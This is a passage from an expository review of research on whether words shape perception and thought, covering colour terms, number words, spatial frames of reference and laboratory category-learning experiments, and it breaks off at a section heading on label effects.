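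Suppose there are only two chips, one green and one blue. If everyone uses the same word for both, the word is equally likely to mean either chip. Then P(w | c) is 1, P(c | w) is ½, and the surprisal of each chip is 1 × log₂ 2 = 1. If each chip has its own word, P(c | w) is 1 and the surprisal is 0, because the listener always knows which chip the speaker means.

Having two words does not lower the surprisal if people are equally likely to use either word for each chip. The sum is then ½ × log₂ 2 + ½ × log₂ 2, which is again 1. This is roughly how Tsimane' monolinguals name green and blue. If speakers instead reserved one word for each chip and used the right one 90% of the time, the surprisal would fall to about 0.47. The measure can therefore detect a change in how people use their words even when the number of words stays the same.

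With all 84 chips, the groups had these averages:

| Speakers | Average surprisal | Equally likely chips that would leave the same uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' monolinguals | 5.16 | about 36 |
| Bilinguals naming in Tsimane' | 4.42 | about 21 |
| Bilinguals naming in Spanish | 4.02 | about 16 |
| Spanish monolinguals | 3.70 | about 13 |

The difference between each row of the table and the next was statistically reliable. The bilinguals used Tsimane' colour words more consistently than the monolinguals did, without borrowing Spanish words. Most of them used *shandyes* for green and *yụshñus* for blue. They did not carry over the whole Spanish system, since they had no separate Tsimane' word for light blue.

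The split between green and blue was also incomplete. The researchers measured how much the chips people chose for the two words differed, with zero meaning identical choices. Tsimane' monolinguals scored 0.10, and Spanish monolinguals scored 10.65 for *verde* and *azul*. The bilinguals scored 6.16 in Spanish but only 1.18 in Tsimane'. Learning a distinction in one language had changed how they used the other, but their Tsimane' words still overlapped far more than their Spanish words.

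The bilinguals may also have had more practice with the Spanish words. Malik-Moraleda, Roca and Gibson (2022), in *Color naming in Tsimane'–Spanish bilinguals indicates that differential experience with content domains*, timed 22 bilinguals as they named animals and colours. The bilinguals named animals equally fast in both languages but most colours faster in Spanish, although they rated themselves as better at Tsimane'. The exceptions were black, white and red, each of which has a word that all Tsimane' speakers share. How easily people use words seems to depend on how often they use them, so a learner who knows a new term may still need a lot of practice to use it fluently.

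Both studies measured naming. The first shows that people can give existing words more precise meanings after childhood, but it can't show whether green and blue came to look more different or became easier to tell apart.

Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues measured speed in *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search*. The Himba of north-western Namibia once used a single word for green and blue, but by the time of the study they had a newer term, *grine*, for green and used *burou* for blue. The researchers gave 43 Himba speakers and 28 English speakers in Britain a task like Gilbert's, with one odd square in a ring of 12.

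Both groups found the odd square faster when it lay across the boundary between green and blue. Together they averaged 0.900 seconds across the boundary and 1.014 seconds within a category, and the size of the advantage did not differ reliably between the groups. Himba speakers can evidently have an advantage at a boundary their language has marked only recently. But Wakui and colleagues tested no one who lacked the new word, so their results can't show whether the word produced the advantage. If human vision makes green and blue easy to tell apart, both groups would have done well without the word. An earlier study found no such advantage among the Himba, but it used a memory task, so the two results are not a before-and-after comparison.

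Their other comparison gives better evidence that words have an effect. Himba speakers have a long-standing boundary between *serandu*, which covers reds and pinks, and *burou*. The boundary falls among colours that English speakers call purple, though they have other names for colours further away on either side. Himba speakers were 47 milliseconds faster with pairs of colours that crossed this boundary than with pairs within one of their categories. English speakers were also faster with the pairs that crossed it, but only by 16 milliseconds.

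English speakers were much faster overall, which could have made their difference smaller, so the researchers compared nine people from each group with similar speeds. The Himba speakers still had an advantage of about 36 milliseconds, while the English speakers' advantage of 8 milliseconds was no longer reliable. Nine people per group is very few, but the result suggests that speed alone did not explain the difference between the groups. Contrary to Gilbert's account, the effect did not appear mainly on the right, although the researchers did not control eye movements.

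### Differences other than words

Groups that speak different languages usually differ in other ways too. In the Himba study, the English speakers did the task in a laboratory and the Himba speakers did it in a tent, and the two groups probably differed greatly in schooling and experience with computers. Comparing each person's speed across a category boundary with their speed within a category controls for some of these differences, but not for differences in how well people see particular colours or how much they have had to work with those colours.

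Štěpánková and Urbánek describe an analysis of 203 languages by Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown, who found that languages with one word for green and blue tend to be spoken in places with strong ultraviolet light. Such light can yellow the lens of the eye and make blue look greener. If that is why these languages lack separate words for the two colours, a difference in perception might have caused the difference in vocabulary rather than resulted from it.

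The Tsimane' bilinguals and monolinguals share a first language, which makes them easier to compare. But all the bilinguals lived in San Borja, a town that is more industrialised than the Tsimane' communities, and people there may talk about colour more. The bilinguals had also all learned to read in both languages, so they may have had more schooling than many monolinguals. Malik-Moraleda and colleagues acknowledge that life in the town could have made the bilinguals' colour words more precise even without the Spanish words.

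Nobody assigned people at random to learn Spanish, so those who moved to town and became fluent may already have differed from those who did not, for instance in how much they dealt with traders or manufactured goods. Testing the same people before and after they learned Spanish would rule out existing differences between the groups, but they would still have learned a language, moved to town and encountered new coloured objects at about the same time. To isolate the effect of a word, researchers would have to teach everyone the same distinction and give the word to only some of them, chosen at random.

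## Number words and directions as harder cases

People who use one word for green and blue can still see that the two look different. Seven nuts and eight are much harder to tell apart by looking, so people who need to do so normally count them. Exact numbers may therefore depend on words more than colours do, and researchers have tested this with people who have few or no number words.

Without counting, people can tell exactly how many objects are in a group of up to three or four, and they can estimate the size of larger groups. Infants and many animals can do both. To check whether people are estimating, researchers use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the answers divided by their mean. When people estimate, it stays roughly constant as the groups get larger. If it is 0.15, the standard deviation of the answers is 0.6 for four objects and 1.5 for ten.

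### Matching without number words

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, Gordon (2004) tested seven of them, although four men provided most of the data. In the simplest task, he laid out a line of batteries and asked them to make a matching line. They were fairly accurate with two or three batteries but right only about three-quarters of the time with more. In several harder tasks, they got none of the largest sets exactly right.

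Their average answers were nonetheless almost identical to the correct numbers, so they had understood what Gordon wanted. The coefficient of variation was about 0.15 for sets above three, about the same as for college students who estimate. Gordon concluded that this was a "rare and perhaps unique case for strong linguistic determinism".

Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, repeated several of the tasks with 14 adults, most of the adult population of one village. They also asked speakers to describe quantities of thread spools. When the researchers added spools one at a time, speakers used *hói*, which Gordon had translated as "roughly one", only for a single spool. When the researchers started with ten and took spools away, speakers used it for as many as six. *Hói* probably means something like "few" or "fewer", in which case the language has no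 word even for exactly one.

In the matching tasks, participants always responded by laying out a line of balloons. Only the presentation of the spools changed:

| Presentation of the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced line, parallel to the balloons | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| Parallel line with uneven gaps | 50 of 56 (89%) |
| Line at right angles to the balloons | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Line that the experimenter then hid | 24 of 56 (43%) |
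| Spools that the experimenter dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The high scores with parallel lines count against Gordon's conclusion, because they suggest that the Pirahã understood that one balloon too many or too few would be wrong. But a person can get this task right by putting one balloon beside each spool until the spools run out, without knowing how many there are. The task shows that people can make an exact match without number words, but not that they can think of exactly seven.

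The task with the line at right angles shows that memory is not the only difficulty. The spools stayed in view, yet people did no better than when the experimenter hid them. They could no longer pair the objects by putting them side by side, so they had to keep track of which spools they had matched or know the total.

Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's participants made mistakes with parallel lines because his batteries rolled about on an uneven surface. But when Caleb Everett and Keren Madora repeated the task in another village, people again made systematic errors. *Cross-cultural differences in representations and routines for exact number* (Frank, 2012), a review of the field, describes Everett and Madora's explanation, which is that Madora had earlier held number lessons in the village where Frank's team worked, and people there had encountered invented number words.

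The villagers used none of those words when Frank's team asked them about quantities. The lessons may have taught them to pair objects even though the words did not last, but nobody tested them before and after the lessons. Frank's team had also demonstrated the task with two and three objects and corrected any mistakes. It is therefore uncertain whether the Pirahã would match large sets exactly without any instruction.

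### Number words without counting

The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, have words for one to five. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) tested 55 of them and 10 French speakers. Even the youngest Mundurukú children picked the larger of two sets of 20 to 80 dots about 70% of the time. The Mundurukú could also estimate the sum of two large sets about as precisely as the French speakers.

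They had much more trouble with exact subtraction. They saw dots go into a can and some come out, then chose whether none, one or two remained. They were right almost every time when the can started with fewer than four dots, but only 49.6% of the time when it started with eight. Guessing would have given 33.3%. Since they had a word for every possible remainder, being unable to name the answer can't explain their errors.

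They also used most of their number words loosely. Their expression for five, which means "one hand", could refer to five to nine dots, and they used it on only 28% of trials with exactly five. Pica and colleagues suggest that the Mundurukú lack a counting routine, and that without one, number names may not be enough to give people exact concepts. A learner can therefore have a label for roughly the right thing without having the precise concept.

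The Pirahã and Mundurukú may also have less need for exact numbers than people who use money every day. To separate language from this kind of experience, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua for *Number without a language model* (2011). The four had never learned a spoken or conventional sign language and communicated through their own gestures, known as homesign. They had jobs and recognised money, and most could reliably compare the values of coins and notes.

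In six matching tasks, the homesigners were right 93% of the time with up to three objects but only 33% of the time with more. Spanish speakers who could hear but had never been to school scored 91% on the larger sets, so lack of schooling is unlikely to explain the difference. Even when the objects stayed in view, the homesigners matched only 61% of the larger sets exactly, but they were never off by more than one or two. They raised a finger for each object and used their fingers to decide how many to put out. They did not place the new objects beside the old ones, which would have guaranteed a match.

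Another task tested whether the homesigners understood that a set has an exact number. The experimenter put objects in a box and showed the number on her fingers. She then stirred the objects, removed one, or changed the set in some other way, and asked how many there were. When the number had not changed, the homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time. When it had changed, they never repeated her gesture, and they usually adjusted their answer in the right direction. They seemed to know that every set has an exact number even when they could not work out what it was.

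### Where people's counting stops

Tsimane' adults share a culture, but some can count only to six and others well past 40. In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) tested 30 adults to see whether each person could match quantities exactly only as far as they could count.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words*, half the participants could count to somewhere between 6 and 20, and the other half past 40. They matched a line of pebbles by making another line, either parallel to the original or at right angles to it. The researchers made the sets larger after correct answers and smaller after mistakes. With lines at right angles, the first group began to lose track between 7 and 11 pebbles and the second after 28. People switched from exact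 matches to estimates at or below the highest number they could count to.

This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation between counting and matching, because how high people can count seems to limit how large a quantity they can match. As with the Tsimane' who learned Spanish colour words, though, people who know more number words may differ in other ways, such as how much they have practised with exact quantities.

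The results for parallel lines are harder to explain. People with the smaller counting range were right on only 70% of trials with more than five pebbles, even though they could pair the pebbles directly. Frank's Pirahã participants, who have no number words, did better. The two scores are not directly comparable because the sets and procedures differed, but success at pairing evidently depends on more than vocabulary.

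Awetý, another Amazonian language, has number words beyond the limit of five or ten given in an earlier description. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues (2026) found that all the speakers they asked could count to 20, using expressions based on hands and feet. Twelve speakers matched lines of up to 20 blocks with about 96% accuracy. They could also listen to a series of knocks and put out the same number of blocks, with 87.5% accuracy when the numbers came in random order. A comparison group of Portuguese speakers did not do reliably better. The researchers tested no numbers above 20, so it is unclear whether Awetý speakers could match quantities exactly beyond the range of their number words.

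### Number words as tools

Frank and colleagues call number words a "cognitive technology", a tool for storing exact quantities and comparing them across time and place. On this view, people need number words to remember a particular quantity or work with it. They can understand that a set has an exact quantity without the words, as the homesigners' answers about the box suggest.

Frank's review describes a test in which English speakers did the Pirahã matching tasks while repeating speech aloud as they heard it. They made few mistakes when they could pair objects directly, but they resorted to estimates in the hardest tasks. A task that occupied spatial memory instead did not have the same effect. Number words therefore seem to help only while people can use them, even after a lifetime of practice.

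The English speakers differed somewhat from the Pirahã, though. When the lines were at right angles, the English speakers' errors did not follow the usual pattern for estimates. Frank suggests they improvised, for instance by matching small groups of objects. Experience with exact numbers may help people find other methods when they can't count in words.

Those methods need not involve words. Some people learn to calculate by imagining the beads of an abacus. When experts in India did this while repeating speech, their performance fell only slightly, and tapping their fingers disrupted them at least as much. American students doing ordinary mental arithmetic had great difficulty while repeating speech but none while tapping. Edward Gibson, who worked on both the Pirahã and Tsimane' studies, told Technology Networks, in *Do we need words to think about numbers*, that fingers could also work,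 as long as people have some independent way to represent the number.

Evidence from Australia also suggests that people can work with exact numbers without having words for them. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes research with Indigenous children who speak Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, languages with no words for high exact numbers. These children did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne, but they relied on the spatial arrangement of the objects rather than on language, as the Melbourne children did. This counts against the claim that people need number words, but fits the view that words are one tool among several.

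Pitt and colleagues go further than Frank and argue that language makes large exact number concepts possible. Part of the disagreement is about which abilities count as having the concept. People can understand that adding one object changes the number without counting, but most seem to need some kind of symbol to hold exactly seven in mind.

Number depends on words more than colour does in one respect. People who can't use colour names can still compare two blues by looking at them, but without number words or a substitute, they can only estimate when comparing eleven hidden objects with twelve.

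### Left and right, uphill and downhill

Languages also differ in how they describe where things are. English speakers usually describe objects on a table as left or right of one another, which depends on the speaker's point of view. In the Mexican community of Tenejapa, speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, instead use "uphill" and "downhill", based on the overall slope of the land. *Time and Space in Tzeltal* notes that they do this even for small spaces and have no left-right system for describing where one object is relative to another. Researchers call a system for describing locations a frame of reference.

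In the best-known test, a person memorises a row of toy animals, turns around and rebuilds it on another table. Suppose the person first faces north and the animals face left, which is west. After the turn, left is east, so the rebuilt row cannot face both left and west. Dutch speakers, who use left and right, tend to keep the animals facing left, while Tzeltal speakers tend to keep them facing the same way in the landscape. In a 2004 review, Asifa Majid and colleagues argued from such differences that language can restructure how people think about space.

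But both answers are correct, since the experimenter asks only for "the same" row. The task shows which interpretation people prefer, but not whether they can use the other. In 2011 Peggy Li, Lila Gleitman and colleagues therefore gave Tzeltal speakers problems with only one right answer. The speakers easily solved problems based on their own left and right, and generally did better on them than on problems based on fixed directions in the landscape.

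The same year, however, Daniel Haun and colleagues concluded that Dutch and Namibian schoolchildren, whose languages favour different frames of reference, differed in ability as well as preference. Children told to use the frame they did not normally use had trouble switching and made more mistakes.

The two results may be compatible. Li's problems made it clear what counted as correct, while Haun's children were told to set aside their usual strategy. Children may also find switching strategies harder than adults do. Neither experiment gave people long practice, so those who struggled with the unfamiliar frame at first might still have learned it. For a teacher, the safer approach is to use problems on which the familiar strategy gives a wrong answer and to tell learners when they make a mistake, because otherwise they may keep the old strategy without seeing that it is inadequate.

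### Teaching a linked system

A learner can pick up a single distinction, such as light blue and dark blue, mainly by sorting examples. Examples of seven objects would teach only a rough size, like the one the Mundurukú expression for five conveys. The exact meaning of "seven" comes from its place in a list, as one more than six and one fewer than eight. To count with the list, the learner must say the words in a fixed order, match each word to one object, and understand that the last word gives the total.

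Even English-speaking children, who hear number words every day, can take a year or more to get from understanding "one" to mastering the words up to "ten", according to Frank. They typically learn to recite the list before they can use all of it to count out objects, as do the Tsimane'. *Procedures and principles of number* reports that some Tsimane' who have fully mastered counting out objects still have a poor grasp of the principles behind it. The highest number they could count to predicted how well they understood these principles, but age and schooling were not reliable predictors.

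A procedure that works for one purpose may also fail for another. Speakers of Oksapmin, in Papua New Guinea, traditionally count along 27 points on the body, from one hand over the head to the other. In the late twentieth century, the psychologist Geoffrey Saxe found that people with little experience of money made systematic mistakes when adding 8 and 6. They could count to the eighth point but had no way to keep track of the next six. People who handled money more often had developed solutions, such as using one arm for each number. Oksapmin speakers already had the symbols, but they needed a new procedure to add reliably.

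A teacher of such a system has to explain how the symbols relate to one another and let learners practise the steps that use them. Tests should then require learners to use those relations in new cases. The homesigners' box task does this for number, because the person must work out how the answer changes when an object goes in or comes out. A test of direction words has to make the learner turn around, because someone who always faces north could take "left" to mean "west" and never make a mistake.

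## Training a new category in the laboratory

In the laboratory, researchers can choose a boundary that no single word marks, randomly assign some people to practise it, and compare them with people who did not. This avoids most of the problems of comparing speakers of different languages. Adults can learn a new colour boundary in a few hours from feedback alone. Other categories are harder, and some people fail to learn them in the time allowed.

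### Dividing green in two

In 2002 Emre Özgen and Ian Davies trained people to divide green into two categories. English speakers call the shades on both sides of the new boundary "green", though they can describe them as yellowish or bluish. After the training, people showed categorical perception at the new boundary when they judged whether two shades were the same or different. *Language, Learning, and Color Perception* argues from such results that learning a language could change colour perception similarly. But the shades in each pair appeared one after the other, so the result may reflect memory rather than perception.

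In *Chromatic Perceptual Learning but No Category Effects without Linguistic Input*, Grandison, Sowden and colleagues (2016) used almost the same training with tests that rely less on memory. They randomly assigned 24 volunteers to the training and 25 to a control group. The colours ranged from yellowish to bluish green, with the category boundary in the middle, and also varied in lightness, which had nothing to do with the category. A computer generated each colour at random, excluding only those very close to the boundary, so trainees couldn't succeed by memorising a fixed set.

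Each day's training had two stages. In the first, a coloured square appeared between two grids of eight empty slots, and the trainee pressed a key to send it to the left or right grid. Nobody explained what separated the two groups. The first square could go on either side, and that side determined where the others belonged. Correctly placed squares stayed in their slots, so trainees could compare each new shade with the ones they had already sorted. A misplaced square disappeared with a warning sound. Trainees had to complete at least 20 rounds, three of them without a mistake, which typically took about half an hour.

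In the second stage, the squares appeared one at a time without the grids, so trainees had nothing on the screen to compare them with. Trainees had to complete at least 250 trials and get 25 in a row right, which usually took about ten minutes. After three days, they returned for a shorter refresher and then the test.

All 24 trainees learned the boundary, in about 3,300 trials on average. Most of the improvement came between the first day and the second. Training continued until people met the target, so the time they took is a better measure of difficulty than the perfect success rate. At the typical pace, the four days came to a little over two hours of practice.

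The test measured discrimination thresholds. People saw a circle for an eighth of a second, with two halves of slightly different colours, and reported which way the dividing line tilted. The trained group had lower thresholds than the control group for greens, but not reliably lower ones for blues, which nobody had practised. But the evidence that the benefit applied only to greens is borderline, and nobody took the test before the training, so the comparison depends on the two groups having started out alike.

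If the trainees had acquired categorical perception, their thresholds should have been lowest at the new boundary, but they were no lower there than on either side. Practice seems to have made them better at telling greens apart in general.

In another experiment, Grandison and colleagues studied perceptual learning, a lasting improvement in perceptual judgement through practice. Fifteen people practised the tilt task for eight days, always with the same basic colour in the same part of their visual field. They improved with that colour and its close neighbours, but the improvement did not reliably transfer to a colour from the other region or to a circle elsewhere in view. A better strategy should have worked wherever the circle appeared, so the improvement probably came from an early stage of vision.

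In a third experiment, 21 people with the category training and 25 controls without it did a search task. A coloured disc appeared on a background of a different colour, and people reported whether it was on the left or the right. The controls took longer when the two colours were on opposite sides of the category boundary, which they had never learned, than when they were on the same side (491 milliseconds against 472). Trained people were also slower with colours from opposite sides when the disc was on the left, but not when it was on the right.

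Grandison and colleagues interpret this as the beginning of a category effect that depends on language. But the trained group was never faster across the boundary, and only lost a disadvantage on one side. Several attempts to reproduce differences between the two sides in other colour experiments have also failed. The researchers suggest another explanation, that the left half of the brain may be better at judging where things are. Although nobody taught the trainees names, they were free to invent their own.

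### Giving the shades names

Other experiments taught names from the start. In *Newly trained lexical categories produce lateralized categorical perception of color*, Zhou, Mo and colleagues (2010) gave people new names for shades that shared an ordinary colour word, such as two blues. When people later searched for one of these shades among the other, they were faster if it appeared on the right than on the left. A control group that had the same experience with the colours and the task, but learned no new categories, did not show this difference. Familiarity therefore can't explain the result, but the trained group learned both a division and the names for it, so either could have been responsible.

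Zhong, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Short-term Trained Lexical Categories Cause a Shift of Color Categorical Perception*, raised another objection. Zhou's participants learned a name for one shade, whereas "blue" covers a range. Zhong and colleagues taught people to call one light blue *duān* and one dark blue *kěn*, then tested them with neighbouring shades that they had never named. People found the odd shade faster when the two shades being compared fell on opposite sides of the boundary between the names, which suggests that they had extended the names to similar colours.

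However, people had the same advantage before they learned the names. Training changed only which side of the visual field had the larger advantage, from the left to the right. The pair that straddled the division may simply have been easier to tell apart.

More practice with names may matter. In *The Effect of Trained Lexical Categories on Preattentive Categorical Perception of Color* (Zhong, Ru and Mo, 2020), one group learned names for two greens and two blues over six sessions, and another had only one session. Both groups could tell the four colours apart, but only the first showed a category effect in its brain responses. The first group had also spent much longer looking at the colours, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the names. The study used the same kind of brain signal as Thierry's experiment with Greek speakers, which Martinovic and colleagues attribute largely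 to contrast.

In 2011, Veronica Kwok and colleagues taught 19 adults made-up names for two greens and two blues to see whether this would change the structure of their brains. According to Live Science's *New Way to Bulk Up Your Brain*, the participants listened to the names, said them when the colours flashed up, and judged whether names and colours matched. Scientific American reports that the names were meaningless Mandarin syllables such as *sòng*. The training took 1 hour and 48 minutes, split into five sessions over three days.

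Afterwards, brain scans showed more grey matter in the left visual cortex, including areas that process colour. The change is striking for so little training, but it doesn't show that the shades looked any different to the people who had named them. Grandison and colleagues point out that every task in the training used the names, so it is unclear whether practice with the colours alone would have had the same effect.

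### Textures that half the learners could not sort

Everyone in these colour experiments had seen blue and green all their lives. In *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates*, Pérez-Gay Juárez, Sicotte and colleagues (2019) used black-and-white textures that people had never seen before, built from tiny tiles that came in six pairs. In the simplest version, textures called "Kalamites" contained one tile from each pair, and textures called "Lakamites" contained the other. In harder versions, only some of the pairs distinguished the categories and the rest varied at random. People could not identify the category from any single spot, so they had to judge the overall appearance.

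Everyone had 400 trials in about 40 minutes, with feedback after every answer. People counted as learners if they reached 80% correct and stayed there for at least the last 60 trials. In the first experiment, 28 of 42 did so:

| Tile pairs that distinguished the categories | People who learned | Average trials learners needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 7 of 11 | 140 |
| 5 of 6 | 8 of 11 | 194 |
| 4 of 6 | 5 of 10 | 278 |
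| 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 | 138 |

People learned the version with the fewest useful tile pairs about as quickly as the version with the most, although it should have been the hardest. The groups were small, but Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues concluded that some tiles were easier to notice than others. Counting the clues in a category is therefore a poor way to predict how hard it will be to learn.

A second experiment used the middle two versions. Sixteen of 21 people learned the easier one, and 8 of 20 learned the harder one. The colour trainees had all succeeded with greens, but they averaged eight times as many trials as the fixed 400 each person had here. Some of those who failed might have succeeded with more practice.

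Before and after the training, people in the second experiment also rated how different two textures looked from each other, on a scale from 1 to 9. Learners' ratings rose by 1.8 points for pairs from different categories but did not change reliably for pairs from the same category. The ratings of people who failed to learn did not change reliably for either kind of pair, although they had seen just as many textures.

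Knowing the names might have led learners to give higher ratings without seeing any greater difference, so the researchers also recorded brain activity. An early response linked to visual processing became weaker in learners, and those with the weakest response after training tended to report the largest increase in perceived difference. This supports the idea that perception changed, but the correlation comes from only 18 people.

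Before training began, learners also rated pairs from different categories about a point higher than pairs from the same category, while non-learners rated both kinds about the same. The learners may have picked up the pattern during the rating task, as the researchers believe, or they may have been better at seeing it from the start. Researchers can't randomly assign people to succeed, so comparing learners with non-learners can't fully separate these possibilities.

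### Six ways to divide eight objects

The textures made it hard to separate the effect of a category's structure from the effect of how visible its parts were. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had kept the objects the same and changed only how they were grouped. Their eight objects covered every combination of three features, such as small or large, circle or square, and white or black. There are 70 ways to put four objects in category A and four in category B, but *A boundedly rational model for category learning* notes that only six are structurally distinct. Sorting by size, for example, has the same structure as sorting by colour.

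The table describes one version of each problem. The two scores come from Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, and a higher score predicts a harder problem:

| Type | Objects in category A | Score if learners can focus on the best features | Score if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | All small objects | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| II | Small circles and large squares | 2.00 | 2.67 |
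| III | Small white objects and black circles | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of: small, circle, white | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| V | Small objects except the black square, plus the large black square | 2.31 | 2.60 |
| VI | Small white circle, small black square, large black circle, large white square | 3.00 | 3.00 |

People see one object at a time, choose A or B, and find out whether they were right. Type I is usually easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III to V, which are about equally hard, and Type VI is hardest. People could solve any of the six by memorising eight answers, so the differences in difficulty suggest that they look for regularities instead.

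*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a laboratory replication in which 40 people tried each problem. They continued until they gave 32 correct answers in a row or reached 400 trials. By trial 240, errors had fallen below 10% on every problem except Type VI.

*Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* reports an online replication with 38 people per problem, which stopped after 240 trials. People learned Type I about as quickly as in the laboratory, with errors below 10% by the second block of 16 trials. On the other problems, error rates levelled off near 20%, largely because many people never found the solution. Type II was only slightly easier than Types III to V.

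The usual advantage of Type II may come from the instructions. Pape and colleagues cite work by Kenneth Kurtz and others in which the advantage appeared mainly when people were looking for rules. Some people learned Type II very fast and others slowly, so an average can obscure two different approaches to the problem.

The order also changes when people can't easily separate the features. Most people can judge an object's size without thinking about its shape, but find it hard to separate a colour's brightness from its saturation. With colours that vary in hue, brightness and saturation, Type IV becomes easier than Type II. Young children and monkeys also find Type II harder than Type IV or similar problems.

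Pape and colleagues explain this reversal with a measure of uncertainty:

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the remaining objects that belong to category A. H is 1 if half of them do, about 0.81 if three-quarters do, and 0 if all or none do. The score is the sum of the uncertainties that remain when the learner knows no features, one feature, two features and all three.

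In Type II, the uncertainty is 1 for a learner who knows no features or only one, because half the small objects are in A, half the circles are, and so on. Knowing both size and shape reduces it to 0, but knowing any other pair leaves it at 1. A learner who can focus on size and shape therefore scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A learner who can't choose which features to focus on gets the average for the three possible pairs, (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67, and scores 1 + 1 + 0.67 = 2.67.

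In Type IV, every feature is useful. Three-quarters of the small objects are in A, for example, so knowing that an object is small reduces the uncertainty from 1 to 0.81. Knowing two features settles half the cases and leaves the other half at 1, for an average of 0.5. The total is 1 + 0.81 + 0.5 = 2.31 whichever features the learner considers. Type II is therefore easier than Type IV for someone who can pick out the right features, and harder for someone who can't.

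The scores fit the average error rates well, but there are only six problems and researchers already knew both orders. The reversal is better established than this explanation. It means a distinction with a short definition can be difficult for a beginner who can't yet see the parts the definition mentions. A teacher may need to train people on each part before asking them to combine the parts.

### Simple rules and combined dimensions

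The features in many real distinctions vary continuously instead of taking one of two values. Psychologists call a category rule-based if people can learn it by finding a simple rule they could state in words. They call a category information-integration if people must combine two or more dimensions before they can decide what belongs in it.

Suppose a learner sees lines that vary in length and tilt. If lines longer than 40 millimetres belong to category A and the rest to category B, the learner can classify each line by attending only to its length.

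Now suppose that a line belongs to A when its length in millimetres is a larger number than its tilt in degrees. These eight lines illustrate the problem:

| Category | Lines (length, tilt) |
|---|---|
| A | 30 mm, 10°; 50 mm, 30°; 70 mm, 50°; 90 mm, 70° |
| B | 10 mm, 30°; 30 mm, 50°; 50 mm, 70°; 70 mm, 90° |

The rule "longer than 40 millimetres" now classifies only five of the eight lines correctly. No other cut-off for length does better, and neither does any cut-off for tilt. Someone who follows such a rule will still beat chance, which may make the rule hard to give up. Such categories are hard to put into words in the sense that the correct rule, though easy to write down, is little help to a person who sees lines rather than measurements.

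In 1998 Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed that people learn the two kinds of category with separate systems. One uses attention and working memory to test rules that people can put into words. The other gradually links what people see to the right response. In the second system, a reward signal strengthens connections that were active a moment earlier, so feedback must arrive before their activity fades.

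The theory predicts that delayed feedback will mainly harm the learning of information-integration categories. Todd Maddox, Ashby and Corey Bohil reported this pattern in 2003 with delays of 2.5 seconds or more.

John Dunn, Ben Newell and Michael Kalish challenged this interpretation in 2012. They reproduced the effect when they filled the delay with an image similar to the lines or patterns people were learning, but not when they used a fixed, less similar image. The delay may therefore have hurt learning because the image interfered with people's memory of what they had just seen. The effect was also smaller when the researchers told people the correct category instead of only whether their answer was right.

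The two kinds of task also differ in difficulty, since one requires attention to a single dimension and the other to at least two. The second task could therefore be harder and more easily disrupted even if people learn both with a single system. The examples used in the two tasks may differ too, unless researchers match them.

*Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning* addressed some of these problems by having the same people learn both kinds of sound category, in sessions at least a week apart. The first experiment had 86 people. The second had 93, used the same distributions of sounds for both kinds of category, and added 100 trials to give people a better chance to learn. Some of the behaviours that went with success were common to both tasks, and others were distinct. That is compatible with two systems, but also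 with one system that people use in different ways.

A teacher doesn't need to settle this dispute. Giving the correct category immediately, with the example still in view, should help on either account.

### Learning without feedback

Some people learn a category before anyone tells them whether they are right. In Pérez-Gay Juárez's second experiment, at least six of the people given the easier textures scored above 80% from the start of training. Before that, they had only rated how different the textures in 40 pairs looked, without knowing there were two categories. Looking at many examples can reveal which features tend to occur together.

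Training a new category is unlikely to work if the learner can't detect the relevant difference. Many Japanese adults, for example, have trouble hearing the difference between "rock" and "lock". Three days of practice without feedback did not help when they heard the same difficult pair throughout, but they improved substantially when the training began with exaggerated versions of the two sounds and adjusted the exaggeration to keep their answers accurate. When learners can't notice a difference, a teacher can start with extreme cases and move towards ordinary ones.

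### New examples and longer delays

These experiments mostly tested people soon after training. Grandison's trainees took their test on the fourth day, straight after a refresher, and Pérez-Gay Juárez's participants gave their second ratings after a single training session. Li-Hai Tan, one of Kwok's co-authors, told Live Science it was uncertain whether the brain changes would last. Researchers seldom retest people months later, so how quickly people learn such categories is much better documented than how long the learning lasts.

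The training was also short. Grandison's trainees practised for a few hours, while Russian speakers may use their two words for blue for decades. Years of practice might sharpen perception at a boundary even though 3,300 trials did not. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* offers some evidence against this, noting that trained observers often show weaker category effects or none, even though they tell colours apart faster and more accurately.

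Artificial categories have a correct answer for every example, and the experimenter decides which features matter. Someone learning to read medical scans, by contrast, faces ambiguous cases, misleading features and feedback that may arrive late or never. The two hours people needed to learn to divide green therefore don't show how long a more complex distinction would take to learn.

A high score also doesn't always show what someone has learned. With the eight objects, a person who has memorised every answer scores as well as one who has found the rule. A held-out test, which uses examples not seen in training, can distinguish the two. In the size problem, a researcher could leave the large black square out of training. A learner who had found the rule would sort it correctly at once, while one who had memorised the other seven answers would have to guess or go by its resemblance to the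 other objects.

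## What a label adds

In most experiments that taught people colour names, those who learned the names also learned a new category or got more practice, so it is unclear what the names contributed. A better test is to give everyone the same examples and feedback but give the names to only some people. Several researchers have done this with imaginary aliens. Names sped up learning in some tasks but not in others, and an attempt to replicate the best-known result failed.

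### Leebish and grecious

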